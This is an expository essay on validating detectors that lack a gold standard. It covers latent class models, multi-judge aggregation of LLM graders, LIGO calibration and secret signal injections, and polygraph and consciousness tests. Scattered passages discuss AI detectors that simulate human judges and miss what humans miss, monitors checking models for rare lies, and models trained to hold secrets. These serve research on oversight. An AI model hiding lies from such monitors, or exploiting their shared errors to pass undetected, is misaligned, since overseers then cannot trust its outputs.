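Both tests look better than they are, because the method counts shared mistakes as correct answers. The six estimates fit the six independent frequencies perfectly, so the investigator gets no warning. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) worked out how such estimates depend on the raw data. They concluded that the estimates "have no basis" when independence fails, and advised against using the method in practice.

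Even when the tests' errors are independent, the hidden state may not be the disease. Hui and Walter's method is a simple form of latent class analysis, which divides subjects into hidden groups that explain why the tests agree, but it does not identify what the groups represent. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* applies the method to two tests that both detect antibodies. The hidden state they share is therefore the presence of antibodies, which can remain in the blood long after an infection has ended.

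The difference can be large. Suppose the hidden state in population A is the presence of antibodies, half the people have them, and only 60% of those people are ill now. Test 1 still has an estimated specificity of 90%, which is correct for antibodies. But 20% of the population have antibodies without being ill, and another 50% have no antibodies and are not ill. Among these people, who make up 70% of the population, the share who test positive is (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)/0.7, or 33%, so the test's specificity for current illness is only 67%.

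Two detectors that tracked a good engineer's opinion could produce the same table of frequencies for a collection of pump programs. "Ill" would then mean "a good engineer would call this program faulty", and the estimated sensitivity of 0.9 would measure how well the detector predicts the engineer, so a human simulator could score very well.

### Melioidosis

Melioidosis is a dangerous bacterial infection found in Southeast Asia and northern Australia. Doctors confirm it by culture, growing the bacterium from a patient's blood or other samples. A positive culture is practically conclusive because healthy people do not carry the bacterium. However, experienced clinicians often diagnose the disease in patients whose cultures are negative.

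Limmathurotsakul and colleagues reanalysed the results of culture and four antibody tests for 320 patients with suspected melioidosis in northeast Thailand. Three tests on one population are enough, because they give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. Five tests give 31 frequencies for at most 11 unknowns, so investigators can use the extra frequencies to check the model.

Culture was positive for 119 patients. A model in which the tests' errors were independent estimated that culture had detected only 61% of the infections. But that model predicted that about 49 patients would be positive on all five tests, and 69 were. A second model therefore allowed the antibody tests to be correlated among infected patients. It fitted much better and put the sensitivity of culture at 60%. The estimated specificity of one antibody test rose from 73%, with culture as the standard, to 98%.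 By this estimate, most of that test's apparent false positives were infections that culture had missed.

The researchers then checked the estimate against what happened to the patients. Besides the 119 confirmed cases, 34 patients probably had melioidosis, nearly all because ultrasound showed characteristic abscesses, and another 83 possibly had it. The true prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 74%, a range that includes the model's estimate of 62%.

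That range is too wide to choose between models. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, refitted the same data with other patterns of correlation. The estimated sensitivity of culture was 74% if the antibody tests were correlated only among uninfected patients, and 67% in the best-fitting model, where they were correlated in both groups. Dividing the 119 positive cultures by these sensitivities gives between 161 and 198 infected patients, and the clinical record is compatible with that whole range.

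Keddie and colleagues model the correlation between antibody tests with a random effect, a hidden number for each patient that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on all the tests together. This number could represent the severity of the illness, since severe cases are often easier to detect. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares this kind of model with the multivariate probit, which can give each pair of tests its own correlation. Both models need at least three tests.

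Keddie and colleagues ran simulations in which the true accuracies were known. When the analysis ignored a correlation between tests among infected patients, the 95% interval for the specificity of culture could contain the true value in as few as 8% of the simulated data sets. Treating culture as perfect lowered this to 0%. They recommend allowing for correlation even when nobody is sure it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. Their results are a partial answer to Pepe and Janes. Latent class analysis can improve on a false gold standard, but its estimates still depend on which errors the investigator thinks to model.

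### Many raters

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a related problem in patient records, where several observers may classify the same patient differently. Its method handles any number of observers and categories. It gives each observer a table of error rates, which shows how often they choose each category for each true category.

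To find these tables, the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm usually starts by provisionally treating the majority's answer for each patient as true. It estimates each observer's error rates from those answers, uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every patient, and repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. Like Callendar and Le Chatelier's successive corrections for the gas thermometer, it converges on whatever its assumptions imply.

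The result can differ from the majority opinion. Suppose one observer is right 95% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and a patient is equally likely to be ill or well. If the first says "ill" and the others say "well", the odds that the patient is ill are (0.95/0.05) × (0.3/0.7)² = 3.5 to 1.

But observers who share errors can also dominate the estimate. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, two detectors are each right 80% of the time, and a third is right 90% of the time, on true and false statements alike. If their errors were independent, the first two would both be wrong on 4% of the statements. If they are both wrong on 14%, perhaps because they learned from the same human labels, the independence model estimates their accuracy at 94% and the third detector's at 78%. The best detector looks the worst because it disagrees with the other two when they make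 the same mistake. A direct translator compared with several human simulators could be rated less accurate than them for the same reason.

### AI judges without answer keys

Companies and researchers now often use language models to grade the output of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. Those who use several judges mostly average the scores or take a majority vote, but researchers have also tested Dawid and Skene's method and related statistical models on AI judges.

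Asking the same model again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven small open models judge answers to reasoning problems, ten times per answer. They used three prompts and two sets of problems, one easier and one harder. If ρ is the correlation between repeated verdicts on one item, N verdicts provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For a model with 32 billion parameters, ρ was 0.717, so ten verdicts were equivalent to 1.34 independent ones, and the limit for any number of verdicts was 1/0.717, or 1.39.

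A latent class model that assumes errors are independent treats ten identical verdicts as almost certainly correct. It underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and problem set, and its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value. Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a model that gives each item its own chance of acceptance. On the easier set, the new intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.9, even this model estimated a total error rate of about 0.06 when the true rate was 0.25.

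The estimates made without labels also ran into the mirror solution, in which right and wrong answers are swapped. One prompt did not show the judge the correct answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. With that prompt, all seven judges accepted wrong answers on the harder set at least as often as right ones. The estimates assumed that judges accept right answers more often, so they ranked the answers worse than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.37. Giving the model the correct labels for 10% of the items greatly improved its estimate of how many answers were correct, but raised the AUROC only to 0.41. The judges were weak, and most had extended reasoning switched off, but they failed in the conditions most like those of a superhuman question, where the problems are hard and the judge has no correct answer to consult.

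Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If this continues, the independence assumption will become less accurate as judges improve.

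In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) add a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes go together. They prove that without such terms, a method can keep making mistakes at a fixed rate however many judges it has, even if every judge is better than chance. In their example, the judges nearly all agree whenever the true answer is "yes", but sometimes the answer they agree on is "no". A model that assumes the judges vote independently would then answer "no", while a model that has learned the pattern would answer "yes", because a strong consensus in either direction is a sign of "yes".

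With six language models as judges and no labels, the paper's most flexible method beat a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent on all three tasks. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% for judging whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% for spotting toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% for checking summaries. *CARE* (2026) instead models features that may sway many judges at once, such as an answer's length or style.

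These methods need many items to learn from. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method estimates 25 error rates for each judge. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses only five numbers per judge, one for how closely the judge's ratings follow the shared hidden quality and four for where the judge draws the lines between grades. With 1,600 news summaries, the two methods' scores correlated almost equally with expert ratings, at 0.555 for Dawid and Skene and 0.556 for AGORA, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries, Dawid and Skene's method fell to 0.529, hardly better than the average's 0.526, while AGORA reached 0.550.

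Ranking models requires less information than measuring their accuracy. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, show that a single judge can rank models correctly on a pass-or-fail task even if nobody knows its error rates. The share of a model's answers that the judge passes is f + Jr, where r is the share that deserve to pass, f is the judge's false-alarm rate, and J is the rate at which it passes deserving answers minus f. If J is positive and the judge has the same error rates for every model, a model with a higher r will have more of its answers passed. But they also prove that with three or more grades, the true order may be impossible to recover, even with unlimited data and several judges.

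Internal consistency statistics cannot replace an estimate of accuracy. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a standard reliability coefficient for a judge's verdicts and for the correct ones. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so it could not distinguish an imperfect judge from a perfect one.

Most of these studies measure success by agreement with people. Ahn uses expert ratings as the reference for the summaries, and Balasubramanian and colleagues count a comment as toxic if at least half of the human annotators did. A human simulator would be an ideal judge on such tasks, so a high score doesn't show that the method can recover a truth that people would miss. The summary-checking task is a better test in this respect because its makers deliberately generated summaries with factual errors. Accuracy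 was lowest on this task, but the three tasks differ in too many ways to say why.

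## Gravitational-wave detectors: test signals and the circularity objection

Physicists test gravitational-wave detectors by feeding in an artificial signal and checking whether the analysis recovers it, much as someone might test a judge by planting errors in a summary. The physicists therefore know the right answer even for a phenomenon nobody has yet observed, but the artificial signal may differ from a real one in ways that matter. The sociologist Harry Collins raised this objection in his study of the first claimed detection.

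Gravitational waves are ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916. As one passes, it slightly stretches objects in one direction and squeezes them in another.

### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built detectors from solid aluminium cylinders about two metres long, hung on steel wires. A passing wave would make a cylinder ring at about 1,660 hertz (cycles per second), and crystals glued around its waist would turn the ringing into an electrical signal. The random motion of the aluminium's atoms also makes a cylinder vibrate, so Weber looked for jumps that happened in two cylinders at once.

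In 1969 he reported 17 such coincidences between a cylinder in Maryland and one near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away. The next year, according to APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, he claimed 311 in seven months, concentrated towards the centre of the Galaxy. These results were hard to reconcile with other observations of the Galaxy. Logan explained in *Gravitational waves* (1973) that a source there would have to turn about 1,000 solar masses into gravitational waves every year. Astronomers had calculated that a steady loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have other effects on the Galaxy, and they saw none.

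Weber needed to know how many coincidences would happen by chance. Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973), in *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments*, set a threshold that each detector crossed about 4,000 times a day. There are 864,000 tenths of a second in a day, so by chance both detectors should cross in the same tenth about

4,000 × 4,000 / 864,000 = 18.5

times a day, or 385 times in the 20.8 days of data. The team also measured this rate by delaying one recording relative to the other, which removes real coincidences but leaves accidental ones. The average with a delay was 392. Without a delay there were 531 coincidences, an excess of 139.

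Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reports that Richard Garwin and James Levine of IBM saw no signals in 18 days, and that Anthony Tyson of Bell Labs saw none in three months. By the late 1970s, only Weber believed his detections.

### The experimenter's regress

Collins interviewed physicists during the dispute and discussed it in his book *Changing Order* (1985). Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, quotes the argument that Collins called the experimenter's regress. It has four premises:

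1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, we need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if detectable waves reach the Earth, and no signal if they don't.
4. We can't know which result is correct until we have used a good detector.

Nobody can therefore identify a good detector without already knowing the answer. Weber's detector registered waves and his critics' detectors did not, so judging which worked required knowing whether the waves were there.

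The argument depends most on the second premise, that a detector can be tested only by its result. Many instruments have an obvious sign of success. Collins had also studied physicists trying to copy a new type of laser, and Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, quotes his remark that there was never any doubt about when one was working. A gravitational-wave detector had no such sign. Collins added that building one takes skill that written instructions cannot fully convey, so a replication may fail only because the new detector was built badly.

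The copies also differed from Weber's original. Tyson's cylinder resonated at 710 hertz, so a defender of Weber could argue that the waves occurred only at higher frequencies. That would hardly explain why Garwin and Levine found nothing at 1,695 hertz.

According to Collins, the physicists broke the circle by negotiation. They told him they had judged experiments partly by the experimenter's reputation, the size of the laboratory and even nationality. He thought one critic's forceful campaign had done more than any single result to end the debate. Weber did face some public pressure. Inside Science describes a meeting in June 1974 at which Garwin offered to sit down without giving his talk if Weber or his collaborator David Douglass would stand up and admit a mistake. Neither did. But, as Feiten points out, the physicists' use of social criteria does not show that they lacked scientific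 ones. Collins denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational.

### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* that the critics had good reasons to reject Weber's results. The critics exchanged data and programs to check each other's work. They also ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data, in case their own method was missing a signal, and still found nothing.

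Weber's analysis contained serious mistakes. A letter in Physics Today in December 1974 describes a programming error that Douglass had found the year before. The program divided the data into records of 1,000 time bins. If one detector crossed its threshold in the first or last bin of a record, the program wrongly counted a coincidence with the other detector's next crossing. This error produced nearly all the supposedly real coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber also reported coincidences between data that two detectors had recorded four hours apart.

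These mistakes are a good answer to part of the regress. A program that pairs events from different times is faulty whether or not gravitational waves exist, so people can sometimes find a fault by examining how an instrument works, without knowing what it should read. The second premise is therefore too strong. But exposing Weber's mistakes only removed his evidence. To show that waves as strong as he claimed were absent, the critics also had to show that their own detectors would have responded to them.

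For this they used calibration, sending pulses of known energy into their cylinders and detecting them. Franklin writes that Weber could not detect such pulses, but Weber's 1973 paper reports some success. His coincidence method caught an estimated 20% of pulses with an energy of kT (a measure of the cylinder's thermal energy), 5% of pulses a tenth as strong and 1% of pulses a sixtieth as strong. These figures hardly help his case, because if the real pulses were as weak as the weakest test pulses, his seven coincidences a day would imply about 700 pulses a day.

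Weber accepted that the critics' analysis was better at finding short pulses like the artificial ones. He concluded that real gravitational waves must last longer. The critics then searched for longer pulses, again without success.

Collins replies to Franklin that calibration assumes a "near identity of effect" between the artificial signal and the real one. The critics' electrical pulses pushed on one end of the cylinder, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his results longer if he had refused to accept the pulses as a fair test.

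Weber did suggest one relevant difference, that a gravitational wave might release energy stored in the metal and so produce a much larger signal than expected. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* describes how Ronald Drever's group tested this by injecting pulses too weak to detect for two months, none of which was amplified enough to become visible. Someone defending Weber could reply that only a real gravitational wave releases the energy, so Collins is right that calibration cannot force agreement. But that reply assumes a new physical effect for which there was no other evidence, while the critics needed only the accepted theory of how a metal bar vibrates.

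### How LIGO calibrates its mirrors

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, LIGO, has one detector at Hanford in Washington State and another at Livingston in Louisiana. Each has two arms at right angles, four kilometres long, with mirrors at the ends. A gravitational wave makes one arm slightly longer than the other, and laser light travelling along the arms reveals the difference. Physicists express the size of the wave as the strain

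h = ΔL/L,

where L is the length of an arm and ΔL is the difference between the two. The first wave LIGO detected had a peak strain of 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a ΔL of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a few thousandths of the width of a proton. Weber's bars measured strains hundreds of thousands of times larger, so they had no chance of detecting such a wave.

To calibrate the detector, physicists shine a second laser on an end mirror and vary its power. Light pushes on whatever reflects it, with a force of 2P/c, where P is the power and c is the speed of light. If the power varies f times a second, a hanging mirror of mass m moves back and forth by

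x = 2P / (cm(2πf)²).

With a power of 1 watt, a mirror of 40 kilograms and a frequency of 100 hertz, the movement x is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, a hundred times the movement in the first detection. This calculation needs no assumption about gravitational waves. Two other methods check the result, one based on the wavelength of the main laser and the other on a radio-frequency oscillator.

The calibration shows how the detector responds when a mirror moves, but the link between a moving mirror and a gravitational wave comes from general relativity. In *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that moving the mirror with a laser is not quite equivalent to a real wave. The laser applies a force to the mirror, which a real wave does not, and the detector's response differs at high frequencies. They consider this difference well understood. Collins's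 objection still applies, but far less is in doubt than it was for Weber's bars.

The same laser can move the mirror in the pattern that a pair of merging black holes would produce. After each of LIGO's first two detections, the team injected ten signals similar to the one detected. The analysis recovered 19 of the 20. The one it missed was so weak that ordinary noise could easily have pushed it below the threshold.

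Such tests can still share an error with the search they check. *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (2026) describes artificial signals that imitate those from spinning neutron stars, the small, extremely dense remnants of larger stars. Searches for real signals use the same software to adjust for the Earth's motion. A mistake in that software would distort the artificial signal and the pattern the search looks for in the same way, so the search would pass the test but might miss a real star.

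### The secret injection of 2010

Physicists may treat a signal they know is artificial differently from a possible discovery. The teams running LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, therefore let a few members inject artificial signals without telling the others, who knew only that this might happen.

On 16 September 2010, a strong fake signal appeared in both LIGO detectors as a test. The team, not knowing it was fake, alerted astronomers, who searched part of the sky for an accompanying flash and found none. Over the next six months, the physicists checked for instrumental faults, wrote a paper announcing a discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They learned the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when they opened an envelope at a meeting in California.

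The exercise tested the whole process, including how much evidence people would demand. It also exposed mistakes in the test itself. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, but the injection team had meant to imitate a black hole merging with a neutron star. The direction the analysts found for the source also differed from the intended one. According to LIGO, the injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a wrong sign at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the intended values. Anyone comparing the analysis with the planned signal would at first have blamed the analysts for the injection team's errors. The same could happen with models trained to hold secrets, the AI counterpart of injected signals, if training did not implant quite what the researchers intended.

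### False alarms and the 2015 detection

LIGO shifts one site's data in time, much as Weber did, to estimate how often noise will look like a signal. A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, so any coincidence after a shift of several seconds must be accidental. Each shift provides another sample of accidental coincidences, and many shifts can make a few weeks of data equivalent to thousands of years.

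*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that, for the 2010 signal, 100 shifts could show only that such a false alarm happens less than once in 23 years. Many more shifts gave 200,000 years of background, with five coincidences at least as strong as the signal, or one in 40,000 years. The team had searched six categories of event, any of which could have produced a false alarm, so it divided the 40,000 years by six and got about one in 7,000 years. The estimate was cautious because all five coincidences paired the injected signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston.

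On 14 September 2015 a signal reached Livingston and, 6.9 milliseconds later, Hanford. Its frequency rose from 35 to 250 hertz in about a fifth of a second. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott 2016), the LIGO and Virgo teams' paper, reports two independent searches. One compared the data with about 250,000 patterns calculated from general relativity, and the other looked for any burst that appeared at both sites.

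| | 2010 injection | 2015, calculated patterns | 2015, any burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background from shifted data | 200,000 years | 608,000 years | 67,400 years |
| Equally strong false alarms | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Categories searched | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 1 in 7,000 years | below 1 in 203,000 years | below 1 in 22,500 years |

The search based on general relativity gave a significance of more than 5.1 standard deviations, so noise had less than a 1 in 5 million chance of producing such a strong signal during the 16 days of data. The signal matched the merger of two black holes with 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun. The search for any burst gave 4.6 standard deviations, so the detection did not depend on assuming what the signal should look like.

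Time shifts measure only accidental coincidences, so they cannot reveal a fault that affects both detectors at once. Weber's programming error was such a fault, and his delayed recordings did not reveal it. LIGO's physicists therefore also looked for common causes. They exposed the detectors to magnetic fields, radio waves, sound and vibration to measure the response, then examined the records of sensors at each site. Disturbances during the one-second interval containing the signal could explain at most 6% of its strength.

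They also had to rule out a secret injection by their own collaboration as the common cause. According to slides from LIGO (2017), members remembered the 2010 exercise and had to be told that nobody had organised one this time. Biwer and colleagues report that there were no plans for more secret injections.

### The neutron-star merger of 2017

The 2015 evidence was strong, but all of it came from LIGO, because Virgo was being upgraded and astronomers did not expect merging black holes to emit light that telescopes could detect. Neutron stars are made of matter, so a merger of two should produce a visible explosion.

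On 17 August 2017 LIGO and Virgo detected such a merger. NASA's Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after it ended. Fermi sees about 40 short bursts a year, so the chance of one arriving within 1.7 seconds of a given moment by accident is about

40 × 3.4 / 31,600,000,

or four in a million. The gravitational-wave detectors placed the merger about 130 million light-years away, in a patch covering less than a thousandth of the sky. Within 11 hours, astronomers using a telescope in Chile found a new point of light there, in a galaxy at about that distance. Over the following days it faded and reddened, as theorists had predicted for colliding neutron stars.

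This was the independent reference that Weber and his critics had lacked. The satellite and the telescopes shared no mirrors, calibration or software with LIGO, and they could easily have found nothing. The distance to the merger was also a rough check on LIGO's response to a real wave. Physicists calculate the distance from the strength of the signal, so a detector that registered waves at half their true strength would have placed the merger about twice as far away. The check is rough because the tilt of the stars' orbit also affects the signal's strength. It also relies on general relativity to calculate how strong the waves were at the source.

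Telescopes still cannot confirm most of LIGO's detections, which are mergers of black holes. But the neutron-star signal moved the same mirrors and passed through the same range of frequencies as the 2015 black-hole signal, so trusting LIGO on black holes means trusting it in conditions similar to those in which telescopes have confirmed it.

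## Lie detection and consciousness tests in people

Tests for lying or consciousness are harder to confirm than LIGO's detection of a neutron-star merger, which telescopes confirmed without using any part of LIGO. These tests are usually checked against what the person reports, but liars may never admit the lie, and some patients cannot answer.

### What a polygraph test compares

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Lying can affect all of these, but so can fear. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, points out that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think they are guilty. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to different questions rather than look for one fixed sign of lying.

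The comparison-question test is the most widely used method. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* gives the example of a robbery. The examiner asks whether the suspect robbed the shop last night, and also asks a comparison question, such as whether the suspect has ever taken something that belonged to someone else. Examiners word the comparison question so that nearly everyone will lie or at least feel unsure when answering it. A guilty suspect should react more strongly to the robbery question, and an innocent one to the comparison question. But an innocent suspect may also react more strongly to the robbery question, knowing that it could send them to prison.

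The concealed-information test is designed to detect memory rather than lying. If the police have kept some detail of a crime secret, the examiner shows it among similar items and checks whether the suspect reacts to it most. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026), examiners questioned people about a mock theft in four rounds, each with one key item and four neutral ones. Someone who knew nothing about the theft and found all the items equally striking would have a 1 in 625 chance, or (1/5)⁴, of reacting most to the key item in all four rounds.

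This reasoning needs no theory of how liars feel, but it needs a detail that the culprit remembers and innocent suspects have not heard. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, argue that real cases rarely provide one. Japan is the only country where the police use the method widely, and even there they give about 5,000 tests a year, enough for 0.6% of the crimes they investigate.

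### The 2003 review

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy, but only 57 met minimal scientific standards and contained usable data. The median AUROC was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results (3,099 examinations) and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations. Concealed-information tests scored slightly higher than comparison-question tests (0.88 versus 0.85), but the difference could have been due to chance.

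In studies where about 10% of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43% to 100%. Newer studies did not report higher accuracy than older ones.

The council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have not learned how to beat them. It thought accuracy in practice was probably lower than in the studies. Most of the laboratory studies used mock crimes, so the experimenters knew the right answer, as they do with LIGO's artificial signals. Mock crimes also share a weakness with those signals, which is that they can differ from the real thing. A student who has pretended to steal something has much less to fear than a real suspect. People can also deliberately alter every reaction that a polygraph records, a problem that does not arise when testing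 a thermometer.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Government agencies also use the polygraph to screen employees who are not suspected of anything in particular. The National Research Council worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees included ten spies and the test had an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than it thought realistic:

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
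|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first threshold, a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (80% against 16%). A failed test therefore raises the odds that an employee is a spy from 1:999 to 5:999, which means that only about 0.5% of employees who fail are spies. If half the employees were spies, as in a typical laboratory study, that figure would be 83%, but the AUROC would still be 0.90.

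The second threshold classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. Accuracy is misleading in the same way when a detector checks a mostly honest model for rare lies.

Doctors use imperfect tests to screen for rare diseases, but they usually have a more accurate test for the people who screen positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the council advised agencies that use it for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Screening questions are also vague. Employees asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know what counts, and may believe they are lying when their answer is true.

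### How confessions distort the evidence

Researchers who study lie detection in real investigations mostly rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. But examiners press suspects who fail the test to confess, so the test result affects which cases the researchers can use.

William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, showed in 1991 how badly this could mislead them. Charles Honts and Steven Thurber reproduce his example in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). It involves 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph test no better than a coin toss. The examiner tests the guilty suspect first in half the cases, and tests the second suspect only if the first one passes. One in five of the guilty suspects who fail then confesses, and nobody else does.

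Of the guilty suspects, 400 take the test first and 200 take it after an innocent suspect has passed. Half of these 600 fail, and 60 of those who fail confess. Each confession also clears the other suspect, who in 40 cases never took the test and in the other 20 had already passed it.

| | Tests given | Wrong results | Cases confirmed by a confession | Wrong results among confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
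| Guilty suspects | 600 | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Innocent suspects | 600 | 300 | 20 | 0 |

A researcher who studies only the confirmed cases will find that the test was right every time, because all 600 mistakes are in unsolved cases.

The National Research Council gives a less extreme example. Suppose 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the test, and 30% of those who fail confess, compared with 10% of those who pass. Then 60 people who failed and 10 who passed confess. Among those who confessed, the test seems to catch 60 of 70, or 86%, when it really catches 67% of guilty suspects. Because suspects who fail are three times as likely to confess, the odds of having failed are three times as high among those who confessed as among all guilty suspects, at 6 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

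Some confessions are also false. If an innocent suspect fails the test and then confesses under questioning, the researchers will count the test's error as a correct result. They can't rely on the police to notice false confessions. Geven (2020) describes an experiment in which investigators watched true and false confessions by prison inmates and judged only 53.9% correctly, about what guessing would give.

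### The defenders' reply

Honts and Thurber object that Iacono chose his assumptions to produce the result. In their experience, examiners commonly test all the suspects in a case. Guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, when the police find new evidence, and some cases are solved without a confession. They also offer evidence that the bias is small in practice.

A 1996 study by Honts found that the polygraph was no more accurate in cases confirmed by confessions than in those confirmed by physical evidence or witnesses. This comparison is relevant but does not entirely remove the problem, because a failed test may lead the police to look harder for evidence against that suspect, so the other evidence may depend on the test too.

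They also cite a review of 215 people whom American courts had wrongly convicted and later exonerated, and whose cases involved polygraph tests. Before trial, 44 of them had passed a test and 23 had failed. A coin toss would have produced about as many failures as passes. However, these people are an unusual sample, because passing may have helped some of them win their release, and other innocent people who passed may never have been charged.

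Their third argument is that confession bias should make the polygraph look much more accurate in real cases than in the laboratory, and that earlier reviews found no such gap. But when Honts and colleagues later combined 138 sets of results, they found one. The correlation between the test result and the truth (1 would be perfect) was 0.76 in real cases and 0.64 in experiments. They attribute the gap to the stronger motivation of real suspects. Confession bias would also produce it, and they acknowledge that the field studies' methods were "disturbingly invariant", with nearly all relying on confessions.

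The most interesting reply is a method devised by Avital Ginton that does not need confessions. It uses pairs of people who contradict each other about the same event, so that one of them must be lying. If the test is right with probability a for liars and truth-tellers alike, and its errors are independent, the two people will get opposite results with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If 68% of pairs get opposite results, a is either 0.8 or its mirror solution, 0.2. Hui and Walter's method has the same ambiguity. According to Honts and colleagues, the two studies that used paired tests found accuracy at least as high as the average of the field studies.

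The independence assumption is doubtful, though. An examiner who has failed one person may expect the other to pass, and this expectation could affect the second test. In the worst case, an examiner who tossed a coin for the first person and gave the second the opposite result would appear to be right every time. In *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique*, Ginton (2020) reports that critics praised the idea but rejected its results, and accuses them of misunderstanding the data.

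The laboratory studies are enough to show that the polygraph does better than chance, because they don't rely on confessions. Neither side has established how often it is wrong in real cases, and Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) maintain in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* that this error rate is still unknown.

Better field studies could in principle measure it. The National Research Council suggested storing test results and not acting on them until investigators have established the truth independently. The same precaution would help with AI. If engineers search thoroughly for faults only in the programs that a detector flags, they will confirm many of its correct warnings but find few of the faults it missed. They should choose which programs to examine without looking at the detector's readings.

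### Measuring the complexity of a brain's response

Doctors usually judge from behaviour whether a brain-injured patient is conscious. Patients in a vegetative state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness, while minimally conscious patients show slight or intermittent signs, such as following an object with their eyes. Patients who are paralysed or cannot understand speech may be conscious without showing it. *Practice guideline update recommendations summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate of diagnostic error at around 40%.

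Other brain signals have not solved the problem. The P300 brain wave, for example, accompanies awareness in some experiments, but *Illuminating consciousness* notes that it has also appeared in comatose patients.

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index, which measures how the brain responds to a direct stimulus, so the patient does not have to hear, understand or do anything. A magnetic coil held against the head stimulates a small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for about 300 milliseconds. Software then estimates which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and makes a table with a 1 for each significant response and a 0 everywhere else.

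The index depends on how well this table compresses. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm reads a sequence from left to right and divides it into as few pieces as possible, where each piece copies something that came earlier and adds at most one new digit. For example:

- 0000000000000000 takes two pieces
- 0101010101010101 takes three
- 0001101001000101 takes six.

The index is low when only one spot responds or the whole cortex does the same thing at once, because the table is then repetitive. It is high, up to about 1, when many regions respond in different ways at different times. According to *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, Casali and colleagues found values of 0.19 to 0.31 in vegetative patients and 0.32 to 0.49 in minimally conscious ones.

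### Setting the cutoff on people who could report

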